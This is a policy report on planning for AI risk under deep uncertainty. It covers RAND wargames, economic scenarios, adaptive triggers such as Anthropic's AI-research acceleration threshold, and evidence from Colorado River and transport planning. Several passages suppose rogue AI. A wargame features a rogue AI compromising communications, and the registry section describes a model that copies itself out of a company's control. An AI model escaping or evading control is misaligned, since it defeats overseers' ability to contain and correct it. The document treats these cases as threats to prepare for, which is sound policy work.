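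*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, and on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A government could justify that without settling either question, since it would also help against a natural outbreak.

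The largest set of games concerned the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and three RAND colleagues, 2026) combines the results of 26 games that people from government, business and civil society played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that advanced AI could quickly displace whole categories of workers and that existing safety nets might not cope. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace all the government's current tools.

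### When the groups agree

In the 26 games, players responded to scenarios about economic disruption that RAND had written. Their agreement suggests that unemployment support would be an early weakness in such a crisis. It is not evidence that the crisis will happen, and Slow Burn describes a future in which it doesn't.

The same caution applies to the robot insurgency. All four groups debated who had carried out the attack, but that information was omitted from the scenario by design. All four also wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, but in the scenario the government was considering a shutdown of digital systems from the start. The groups' shared wish for a back channel to China for dealing with rogue AI, set up before any crisis, is more informative because the published summary of the scenario mentions nothing like it.

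Four runs are also too few to show how common a reaction is. If only half of all such groups would ask for a back channel, the chance of seeing it in all four runs would still be 1 in 16. Not all the players were people who would make these decisions. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. One group of twelve had a single official and nine junior analysts.

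An analyst who reports only what most groups said can miss the most important remark. In the second turn, all four groups recommended a response that relied on coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications needed for that coordination. If that is right, the other three groups' plans might have failed on the first day.

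Running an exercise more times makes it more likely that someone will notice such a flaw. If one group in four would notice it, there is a 32 percent chance that four groups will all miss it, and a 6 percent chance that ten will. These figures assume that the groups think independently, but ten groups from the same few Washington institutions may all overlook the same thing.

### Judging economic policies across a few scenarios

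Experts can also write the scenarios and judge the policies themselves, as Dynan and colleagues do for the US federal budget. They define each of their four scenarios by how it differs from official projections for the next 30 years. They decline to assign probabilities to the scenarios because they consider doing so exceedingly difficult.

In the first scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth outside farming and government, and all incomes rise in proportion. After 30 years, the economy is 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be, and federal debt is 136 percent of GDP instead of 175 percent. But 30 of those 39 points arise because government spending grows more slowly than the economy. For example, pensioners' benefits rise only with prices after they retire, so some pensioners would fall behind workers. Congress has usually kept most spending other than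 the largest benefit programmes roughly in line with GDP, so part of the saving may never appear. In response to this scenario, Dynan and colleagues consider raising spending and cutting taxes to stay closer to the historical pattern.

Their other scenarios call for different measures, such as redistributing income, supporting people who lose their jobs, and changing how the government taxes capital or who owns it. They recommend no single policy for every case, but say that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable.

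Researchers at Google DeepMind have looked for such policies. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the company's DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies. They consider each policy's effects on people's welfare and agency, including their democratic power, as well as its feasibility and its durability across scenarios. A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 measures across conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It favours a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

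A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose it guarantees $15,000 a year and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone earning $10,000 would receive $10,000, someone earning $30,000 would receive nothing, and someone who lost all their income would receive the full $15,000. The last column of the table applies this invented version to Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, assuming that displaced workers used to earn more than $30,000 and now earn nothing.

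| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Change in annual payments per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | Falls as low earners' pay rises |
| 2. Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | None |
| 3. Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | Up $30,000 |
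| 4. Permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | Up $90,000 |

The table shows why the policy is attractive when nobody can forecast job losses. Payments rise automatically with the number of people who need them, so the government doesn't have to predict which scenario will occur. But the policy does nothing about the growing inequality in the second scenario, because everyone below the top fifth has the same income as they would without AI and so receives the same payments. To address that, the government would have to link the guarantee to average income. In the fourth scenario, it would also have to tax capital, because a tax on wages would bring in less while payments would be three times as high as in the third.

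Dynan and colleagues leave out the possibility that AI has little economic effect, because it would raise no significant new issues for the budget. That is reasonable when deciding how to respond to AI, but it removes the future in which a government would most regret having prepared for AI. If Congress spent the first scenario's whole gain in advance and the extra growth never came, debt would end up above 200 percent of GDP. Anyone choosing a policy now should also consider a future like Slow Burn.

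The DeepMind paper used an automated evaluation with many agents, which makes it easy to test 24 measures in many conditions. But if the agents share one language model, they may also share its mistakes, as Ross and Ross's simulated experts could. The paper's strategy and those of Dynan and colleagues don't compete directly with Sytsma's incentives for vertical automation. Those incentives try to influence how companies automate, while a negative income tax deals with the consequences, so a government could adopt both.

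### Using games and ensembles together

A game can give a modeller rules of behaviour that nobody would have written down otherwise. One rule suggested by the robot insurgency game is that officials won't work closely with China until they are fairly sure that China didn't launch the attack. Suppose the number of compromised systems doubles every day until the two countries act together. The number will grow fourfold if investigators need two days to identify the attacker, and 128-fold if they need a week.

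An analyst could put this rule into a simulation and vary the speed of the attack, the time needed to identify the attacker and the share of infrastructure with manual backups. Scenario discovery would then show which combinations lead to disaster. For example, manual backups might be enough against a slow attack, whoever is behind it, but fail when the number of compromised systems doubles daily and identifying the attacker takes more than three days. The next exercise would use the second case, because the simulation depends most on what officials would do there.

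Choosing cases this way would save a lot of effort. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat their exercise with changes, such as giving the players a fast way to identify the attacker. Testing four such changes in every combination would take 16 versions of the exercise. Running each version four times with twelve people would take 64 games and more than 1,500 hours of players' time. Researchers could first simulate all 16 versions in thousands of futures to find the few worth playing.

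Computers can also help write the scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that starts from a description of the present and a list of possible events, and generates a scenario for every outcome it can reach within a set number of steps. For six countries in January 2021, with up to five events, it produced eight outcomes. Across those outcomes, five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that actually did so in the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three only about 2 percent of the time. But the researchers built the program after those wars had started, so hindsight may have influenced which events they included.

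Players aren't limited to events that someone has listed, as the program is. In the case with the fast attack and the slow investigation, for example, a group might decide to call Beijing on the first day, before anyone knows who is responsible. One game wouldn't show how often real officials would do that, but it would justify adding a version of the model in which they do.

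## Policies that change when a trigger is met

Analysts call a policy adaptive if it states in advance how it will change as events unfold. For example, a government could decide before a crisis that it will call Beijing as soon as an attack has compromised a certain number of systems, whoever is responsible. The indicator that officials watch, here the number of compromised systems, is a signpost, and the value at which they act is a trigger. The adaptive rules in the invented example about AI regulation are a simple case, because they tighten whenever safety research falls behind.

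### Signposts, triggers and pathways

Dynamic Adaptive Planning, a procedure for writing such policies, grew out of work that Warren Walker and colleagues published in 2001. Planners start with a basic policy and list the conditions it needs to succeed. Suppose a government lets AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities. This works only if developers have the skill to run the tests and if they report the results honestly. Some small developers will almost certainly lack the skill, so the government gives them free tests from the start. Dishonesty is less certain, so the government hedges against it by protecting whistleblowers. It then picks a signpost to monitor, such as the number of serious incidents involving models that passed their tests, and a trigger for changing the policy, such as three incidents in a year.

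The last step is to prepare the response early, because writing a law and hiring inspectors may take longer than the time left once the trigger is met. The government could protect the basic policy by adding random outside audits, or correct it by replacing self-testing with outside testing. If events undermine the whole basis of the policy, the planners start again.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues introduced Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways in 2013 and tried it out on Dutch water management. The method arranges several policies in sequence. For each policy, planners look for the adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its goals. For example, a dyke might be high enough until the sea rises by half a metre. Different futures reach the same tipping point at different dates.

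The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose the signpost is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Self-testing is adequate until that length has doubled three times, and outside testing until it has doubled six times. After that, only licensing is adequate. Outside testing takes 9 months to set up and licensing takes 18.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
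|---|---|---|
| Self-testing stops being adequate | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| Outside testing stops being adequate | Month 24 | Month 48 |
| Latest start on outside testing | Month 3 | Month 15 |
| Latest start on licensing, if it follows outside testing | Month 6 | Month 30 |
| Latest start on licensing, if it follows self-testing | Already too late | Month 6 |

If growth is fast, the government can't go straight from self-testing to licensing without leaving a gap. Outside testing would be adequate for only one year, but the government could use that year to set up licensing. A planner who judged each policy separately might reject outside testing because it would soon be out of date.

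### Using an ensemble to set a trigger

If a trigger is met too early, the government acts in futures where it didn't need to, and if it is met too late, the measure isn't ready in time. An ensemble of simulated futures shows how often each mistake would happen.

Suppose the government will need licensing once task length has doubled six times, and wants to know when to start work on it. In each future, task length doubles at a fixed interval of between 3 and 12 months, and progress stalls after between 0 and 12 doublings. If the analyst samples both ranges evenly, licensing becomes necessary in half of the futures. A false alarm is a future in which work starts but progress stalls before the sixth doubling.

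| Start work after | False alarms | Licensing is late if it takes 18 months | Licensing is late if it takes 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 doublings (now) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 doubling | 42% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 doublings | 33% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 doublings | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 doublings | 17% | 33% | 8% |

The best trigger depends on how bad each mistake is. Assuming the futures are equally likely and preparation takes 18 months, the government should start now if being late is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should wait for two or three doublings. But it would gain more by preparing faster. If it could set up licensing in 9 months, it could wait for three doublings and still never be late, with half as many false alarms as if it started now.

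The government could also track the speed of progress and start setting up licensing when the remaining doublings, at the current speed, would take exactly 18 months. Licensing would then be ready in every future that needs it, and false alarms would fall to 23 percent. This works only because the speed in each simulated future is constant. If task length had been doubling every 7 months, the government would start with about 2.6 doublings to go. If the doubling time then fell to 3.6 months, the government would have only about 9 months left, half of what it needs. AI that speeds up AI research could cause such a change, so acceleration is also a signpost.

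Scenario discovery can suggest other signposts because it identifies the conditions under which a policy fails, and those are the conditions to watch. In the earlier invented example, light rules failed mainly when growth was fast and safety progress was slow. Officials can measure growth at least roughly, but nobody has a comparable measure of safety progress, so officials could track only one of the two conditions.

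### Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research

Some AI developers already have their own triggers. Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clear internal thresholds at which their safety requirements rise. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

A model could meet this threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold could also be met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of its overall progress, compared with what it would otherwise be. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

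*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October 2026 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

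It makes sense to let expectations count because benchmarks measure a model after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will always act late. The words "observe or expect" can only make the trigger apply earlier, because an observed doubling counts regardless of what anyone expected.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models.

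Deciding whether a trigger has been met requires judgement even when the evidence is about the past. In August, Anthropic had reported that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. METR saw the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

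The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's later estimate as roughly a doubling, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. With the same relative uncertainty, a company that waited until the whole interval was above 2 would act when its estimate reached about 3.1, while one that acted as soon as the interval included 2 would act at about 1.3. A threshold of 2 therefore means little unless the company also states how sure it has to be that the threshold has been reached.

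A trigger's usefulness also depends on the action it starts. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems, and assess more systematically whether its models do what people intend. But after announcing that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

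### A registry of prepared responses

Mengesha mainly criticizes these triggers for being internal to each company and dealing with one type of hazard at a time. None of them clearly covers a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. If something like this happened, companies and governments would be discussing it for the first time, or without knowing how the others planned to react.

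Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would check these plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills would test them. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts. They might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

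Suppose a developer allows itself 5 days to confirm that a model has escaped, a regulator then needs 7 days to issue an order, and a cloud provider needs 2 days to carry it out. Each plan may look reasonable on its own, but together they take two weeks. If the model can copy itself to new machines within a week, all three plans fail, and nobody would know this until they examined the plans together.

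Mengesha acknowledges serious obstacles. False alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up. Monitoring indicators and keeping staff on standby cost money every year, and the organisations that pay get only a small share of the benefit. Companies like to keep their plans vague to leave themselves room to negotiate, and rival countries have reasons to hide what they can do. Organisations could also file impressive plans that they are unable or unwilling to carry out.

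Mengesha also cites experiments, based on climate negotiations, in which people invested too little in preventing a disaster when they didn't know where the danger began. A registry would show members what the others intended to do but not where the danger begins, so it might solve only part of that problem. Nobody has tried a registry yet, but Mengesha argues that even an imperfect one would be better than none and could start with a few willing organisations, a set of scenarios, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

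### What an 18-month delay means

Members of the US Congress have drafted the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet*, most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The growth in capability over that time is

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

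Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. Task length is the time skilled humans need for the longest tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. If that rate of growth held, task length would double five times in 18 months, and the law would then apply to systems with task lengths 32 times greater than when it passed. At the long-run rate from 2019 to early 2025, a doubling every 7 months, task lengths would be about 6 times greater.

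The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. In 18 months, that would rise to about 860 hours (five months of full-time work) at the faster rate, or about 160 hours (one month) at the slower rate. If the law has to be in force by the time AI can do a month's work, Congress would have to pass it 18 months earlier, when task length reaches 27 hours at the slower rate or 5 hours at the faster rate. Public models have just reached the first threshold and have already passed the second.

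These multiples measure human working time, not difficulty or danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Measurement problems also affect when a trigger based on task length would fire. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on LessWrong, found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times were systematically off. At the faster rate, an error that large would make a trigger fire about four months early or late. The doubling time also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, its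 estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

A bigger question is whether benchmark tasks are the right signpost at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if each doubling takes 3.6 months, a trigger based on real work would fire about 18 months after one based on benchmarks. The delay would be longer if AI improves more slowly at real work, as Naam finds. Benchmarks may be the better guide to the danger of hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked, but real work is probably the better guide to job losses.

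Two features of the draft law could reduce the delay problem. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, although the order would be harder to use well if the evaluators inside companies had to wait 18 months. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. A limit that lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7 would cut growth during any later 18-month delay from 32-fold to about 6-fold.

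Congress could also pass a measure now that takes effect only when a trigger is met. At a workshop in July 2026 with 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations, some groups proposed triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have only built such policies after a crisis forced them to, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. If they are right, the trigger would be enacted too late to help in the first crisis.

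### Measures that need no trigger

A government can avoid the problem of timing by strengthening society against AI accidents and attacks now. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) give this advice in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a short guide written with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They reason that officials who know AI can help with some cyberattacks, but can't estimate how many more attacks there will be, can still reduce weaknesses, stop harm from spreading and keep the ability to adapt.

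*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues that even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that was slower to develop advanced AI overtake the leader. Jackson expects frequent AI accidents because companies are adding unpredictable systems to infrastructure that is already complex and tightly connected. A country's advantage would then depend on how much benefit from AI remains after losses from accidents.

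Some invented numbers show when this could happen. Country A starts using advanced AI two years before country B. Each gains 100 a year, not counting losses from accidents, but B's resilience halves the share it loses.

| Share of the benefit that A loses to accidents | Years until B overtakes A, if resilience is free | Years until B overtakes A, if resilience costs B 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | Never |
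| 30% | 11 | 16 |
| 60% | 5 | 5 |

The middle column is consistent with Jackson's claim that resilience becomes more important as the danger grows. The last column illustrates the usual objection that standing measures cost money in every future, including those where accidents are rare. B pays 5 a year whether accidents would have cost it 10 or 60. A trigger would avoid only some of this expense, because someone has to watch the signpost and keep the response ready.

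Whether a measure should be standing or triggered depends largely on how long it takes to build and how much it costs if it proves unnecessary. Biological surveillance, the players' highest priority in RAND's virus exercises, takes years to build and is seldom wasted, so it works best as a standing measure. An order to halt a model could take effect within days and may cost a company a great deal if the alarm is false, so it makes more sense to prepare the order in advance and issue it only when a trigger is met.

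## Whether the method has improved decisions in other fields

Governments have hardly used exploratory modelling on AI, so the best evidence of whether it helps them comes from water, transport and climate planning. There is good evidence that agencies in these fields used the method, patchy evidence that it changed their decisions, and almost none that the new decisions turned out better.

### The Colorado River Basin Study

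About 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in the United States and Mexico depend on the Colorado River, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026). A 1922 agreement allots 15 million acre-feet a year to seven US states (an acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep), and a 1944 treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million. The river may not carry that much in future. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began a joint study of supply and demand up to 2060. Reclamation first hired RAND to test whether robust decision making (RDM) suited the problem, and then used RDM to structure the main analysis.

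The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. Some flow sequences came from historical records, some from evidence about the climate of earlier centuries and some from climate models. Reclamation already had a model that simulated the river and 12 reservoirs month by month. For the three downstream states, the test was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, stayed above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

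Scenario discovery showed that the downstream states were vulnerable when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. Such conditions appear in the historical record, so the existing rules could fail even without further climate change. The four upstream states, which have to let an average of 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow downstream over any ten years, were vulnerable only under the declining flows found in projections of the future.

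The participants then assembled four portfolios of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third combined all the measures in those two, and a fourth contained only the measures they shared. All four were adaptive policies. A simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, along with the previous five years of flow. Whenever these fell below a trigger, the manager started the next measure on the list. In futures with declining supply, the reliability portfolio and the combined portfolio had the fewest years with a critically low Lake Mead, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well.

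The states and Reclamation went on to develop the measures with the least regret. It's hard to say how much the analysis of 23,508 futures contributed to this. The participants had already identified the measures that most of them could accept when they put the portfolios together, so those measures might have gone ahead without the analysis.

Bloom extended the analysis in 2015 and found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply is about 30 percent or more, all the measures in the study are likely to be insufficient. The region would then need something more drastic, such as water markets or new pricing. The method allowed Bloom to identify a limit to the whole list of options, which a ranking of the four portfolios could not have shown.

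### What happened on the river afterwards

The current rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead expire at the end of 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation used deep-uncertainty methods again when it prepared their replacements. *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* (Callihan, 2026) describes simulating each alternative on 400 sequences of river flow. Reclamation built this set from four ways of estimating future flows because none was clearly the best (Maven's Notebook, *A new lens on the Colorado River*, 2025). It judged each alternative by how well it meets its goals across the flows and by the flows in which it is likely to fail (Bureau of Reclamation, *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty*, 2026).

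Reclamation worked with the University of Colorado Boulder and Virga Labs on a website where the people affected could explore operating strategies for themselves. Among outside experts on the river, Castle, Fleck and colleagues call the work novel in *Comments on the Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, and a coalition comment published by Audubon (2026) calls the draft an important step forward.

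But the states did not reach a deal. The Bureau of Reclamation evaluated six alternatives without achieving consensus on long-term operations (*Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*). Winslow reported in August that the federal government had then issued its own plan, a ten-year framework with detailed rules for only the first two years (*Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*, 2026). By then, the two lakes together held less water than at any time since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963 (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026).

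The lack of a deal is a warning for anyone who hopes RDM will bring rivals together. The method is supposed to help people who disagree about the future agree on a plan, but much of the problem on the Colorado would remain even if everyone agreed about the future. The states and Mexico have rights to 16.5 million acre-feet a year. If the river carries 15 million, they have to give up 1.5 million between them, and if it carries 12 million, they have to give up 4.5 million. A simulation can show how large the loss would be under each plan, but not who ought to bear it. *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water* (Gardner, 2026) lists these excessive allocations among the causes of the river's decline, along with less snow and more evaporation in a warming climate.

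Nobody knows how low the reservoirs would have been without the method, so their low levels don't show that it failed. But an analysis can include the future that occurs and still leave planners poorly prepared for it. The 2012 study had identified a long drought as the main danger to the downstream states, yet Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, describe the actual drought's length and severity as unexpected.

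### Where the analysis seems to have changed a decision

The Inland Empire water agency provides better evidence of a changed decision because it had adopted a plan before working with RAND and revised it afterwards. Lempert and colleagues say the work also helped the agency win support for the new plan, even from ratepayers who doubted climate change.

So far, the improvement has appeared only in the model, where the old plan had high costs in 60 percent of the simulated futures and the new one in 12.5 percent. The planning period runs to 2030, and even then one agency's experience will provide little evidence. With those percentages as the true odds of failure, a low-cost outcome would have a probability of 87.5 percent if the new plan were as good as the model suggests, and 40 percent if it were no better than the old one. Seeing that outcome would therefore favour the first possibility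 by only about 2 to 1. Low-cost outcomes at five agencies with the same odds would favour it by about 50 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent, and neighbouring agencies usually suffer the same droughts.

RAND's study of terrorism insurance may have influenced a national law. Of 17 uncertain assumptions, two mattered most to whether the federal guarantee would save taxpayers money: the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, and the amount a future Congress would pay uninsured owners. Lempert and colleagues say the study contributed significantly to the debate, after which Congress renewed the guarantee. Congress could have had other reasons. Both this account and the one about the water agency come from the researchers who did the work.

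One of the most encouraging cases involved no simulation. In Culver City, near Los Angeles, residents, businesses and traffic engineers disagreed about traffic cutting through a neighbourhood. RAND brought neighbourhood leaders and city staff together to imagine a desirable future, write scenarios and test possible plans against them. *Transportation Planning for Uncertain Times* (Lempert, Popper and Calvo Hernandez, 2022) reports that all the parties agreed on an adaptive plan. This suggests some of the benefit credited to RDM comes from the structured discussion, which a city could hold without paying for thousands of model runs.

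### What transport planners found hard

The Sacramento Area Council of Governments based its 2016 transport plan on a single forecast for 2036. RAND then helped it test the plan in 10,000 futures against four goals, which covered total emissions, emissions as calculated under a state law, the number of trips people make, and the number made by people on low and middle incomes. Smith (2019) reports in *Sacramento Area Council of Governments Peer Review* that the plan met all four goals in 12 percent of the futures, and that four of the seven uncertainties tested mattered most.

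| Uncertainty | Plan's forecast | Range tested | Needed to meet all four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol price per gallon | $4.70 | $1 to $8 | Below $4.70 |
| Miles per gallon of petrol cars | 28.2 | 15 to 50 | Above 22 |
| Employment growth | 49% | 21% to 61% | 40% to 55% |
| Fall in driving when its cost rises by 1% | 0.24% | 0.03% to 0.76% | Above 0.17% |

People make fewer trips when petrol is expensive, while inefficient cars and rapid growth raise emissions. Electric car sales and millennials' driving habits mattered much less for whether the plan met its goals.

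The definition of success partly explains why the 12 percent figure sounds alarming. A future counted as a success only if the plan did at least as well on every goal as in the original forecast, so the forecast only just passed. That is probably why the petrol price limit equals the price the agency had predicted. A future in which people made slightly fewer trips than forecast counted as a failure, just like one in which travel collapsed.

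The agency used the results to examine responses such as a fee for each mile driven, but there is no clear sign that it changed the plan because of them. *Meeting Climate, Mobility, and Equity Goals in Transportation Planning Under Wide-Ranging Scenarios* (Lempert, Syme and colleagues, 2020) calls the study an initial demonstration. The agency's own traffic model was too slow to run thousands of times, so the researchers built a much simpler one with no road network. It divided the population into 450 groups, and the researchers fitted the groups' behaviour to a single run of the full model. Planners from other agencies who reviewed the study asked whether it needed 10,000 runs and what a board of elected officials would do with them. They still thought it was a step forward for the profession, mainly because it helped planners think about uncertainty.

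Transport agencies also told RAND about obstacles that better software would not remove. State and federal rules require them to submit forecasts, so an exploratory study is extra work. Lack of staff time may be the most serious constraint, because the modellers are already fully occupied with the required forecasts and one run of a detailed model can take days. Some modellers took the proposal as criticism, and one asked, "Are you saying that we were wrong?" Leaving uncertainty vague can also be politically useful, because a region with money for a railway now may prefer to build it before anyone examines the futures in which few people use it.

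Even agencies that overcome these obstacles may turn the results back into a forecast. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the provincial government asked Vancouver's transport authority for the probabilities of its three scenarios for the return of passengers, but the authority was reluctant to assign them. It used RDM software to produce thousands of simulated outcomes, and then took the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of daily trips. Anyone who reads those percentiles as probabilities is relying on a guess about how likely the simulated outcomes are, which is the kind of guess the planners had been unwilling to make.

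The National Academies' *Developing a Guide for Incorporating Uncertainty into Long-Range Transportation Planning* (2026) describes a similar simplification in Hampton Roads, Virginia. The region's planners used a few written scenarios instead of RDM and scored each proposed project in every scenario. They presented average scores because they thought the full results would confuse the public and elected officials. An average can hide a project's very poor score in one scenario. Still, Hampton Roads uses the scores in ranking projects for funding, a step most agencies have not taken. Alaska's transport department, for example, is still working out how to connect its scenarios to investment decisions.

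Proponents tend to describe the potential of these methods by the amount of spending they could influence. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Planning in the Age of Uncertainty* calculates that applying them to 5 percent of US transport investment would influence about $15 billion a year. The benefit would be whatever part of that sum agencies would otherwise have spent badly, and nobody has measured it.

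### Experiments on scenarios and forecasts

In an experiment, unlike in a case study, researchers can give similar people the same decision and change only the information they receive. Although 38 percent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning by 1981, Phadnis (2017) found only three experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement. All three used students, and the two that tested whether scenarios change people's confidence reached opposite conclusions.

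Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment closest to RDM, reported in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several objectives and a great deal of uncertainty, using a computer tool that let them explore many strategies. One version of the tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios and the other as forecasts.

Both groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Since both groups faced the same problem, this is good evidence that presentation alone can change a decision.

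The experiment is weaker evidence that scenarios improve decisions, because it measured how often people chose robust strategies, and it is disputed whether those strategies are better. Suppose one fishing policy earns 100 a year unless the fish stock collapses, in which case it earns nothing, and a cautious policy earns 80 either way. The cautious policy has the higher expected value only if the chance of collapse is above 20 percent. A tool that draws attention to the collapse will lead more people to choose the cautious policy, which raises their expected earnings if the chance is 30 percent and lowers them if it is 5 percent. Someone who thinks the forecasts are reliable could therefore interpret the same result as evidence that scenarios bias people's choices.

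The participants also made a recommendation about an invented problem and faced no consequences for it. A minister choosing an AI policy has advisers, lobbyists and an election to think about, any of which could affect the decision more than how a chart presents uncertainty. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) evaluated scenario discovery through both behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers. Using both makes sense because professional decision-makers may use a scenario differently from volunteers.

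### Did optimising models distort climate policy?

Another argument for RDM is that the usual alternative does harm. *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* (Workman, Darch and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about the integrated assessment models behind international climate targets. These models typically look for the cheapest way to meet a temperature limit, and many assume perfect knowledge of the future. Most of their scenarios that keep warming below 2 °C rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air later this century on a scale far beyond anything done so far, often by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon.

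Workman and colleagues argue that the models favour carbon removal partly because of how modellers built them. Optimisation tends to select the technologies easiest to describe in the model and leaves out costs that haven't been priced. In their view, policymakers then treated the resulting pathways as goals, which narrowed the debate about other ways to cut emissions. They propose using RDM to test many portfolios of climate measures, including in futures where carbon removal fails, so that governments could see in advance which plans depend on carbon removal.

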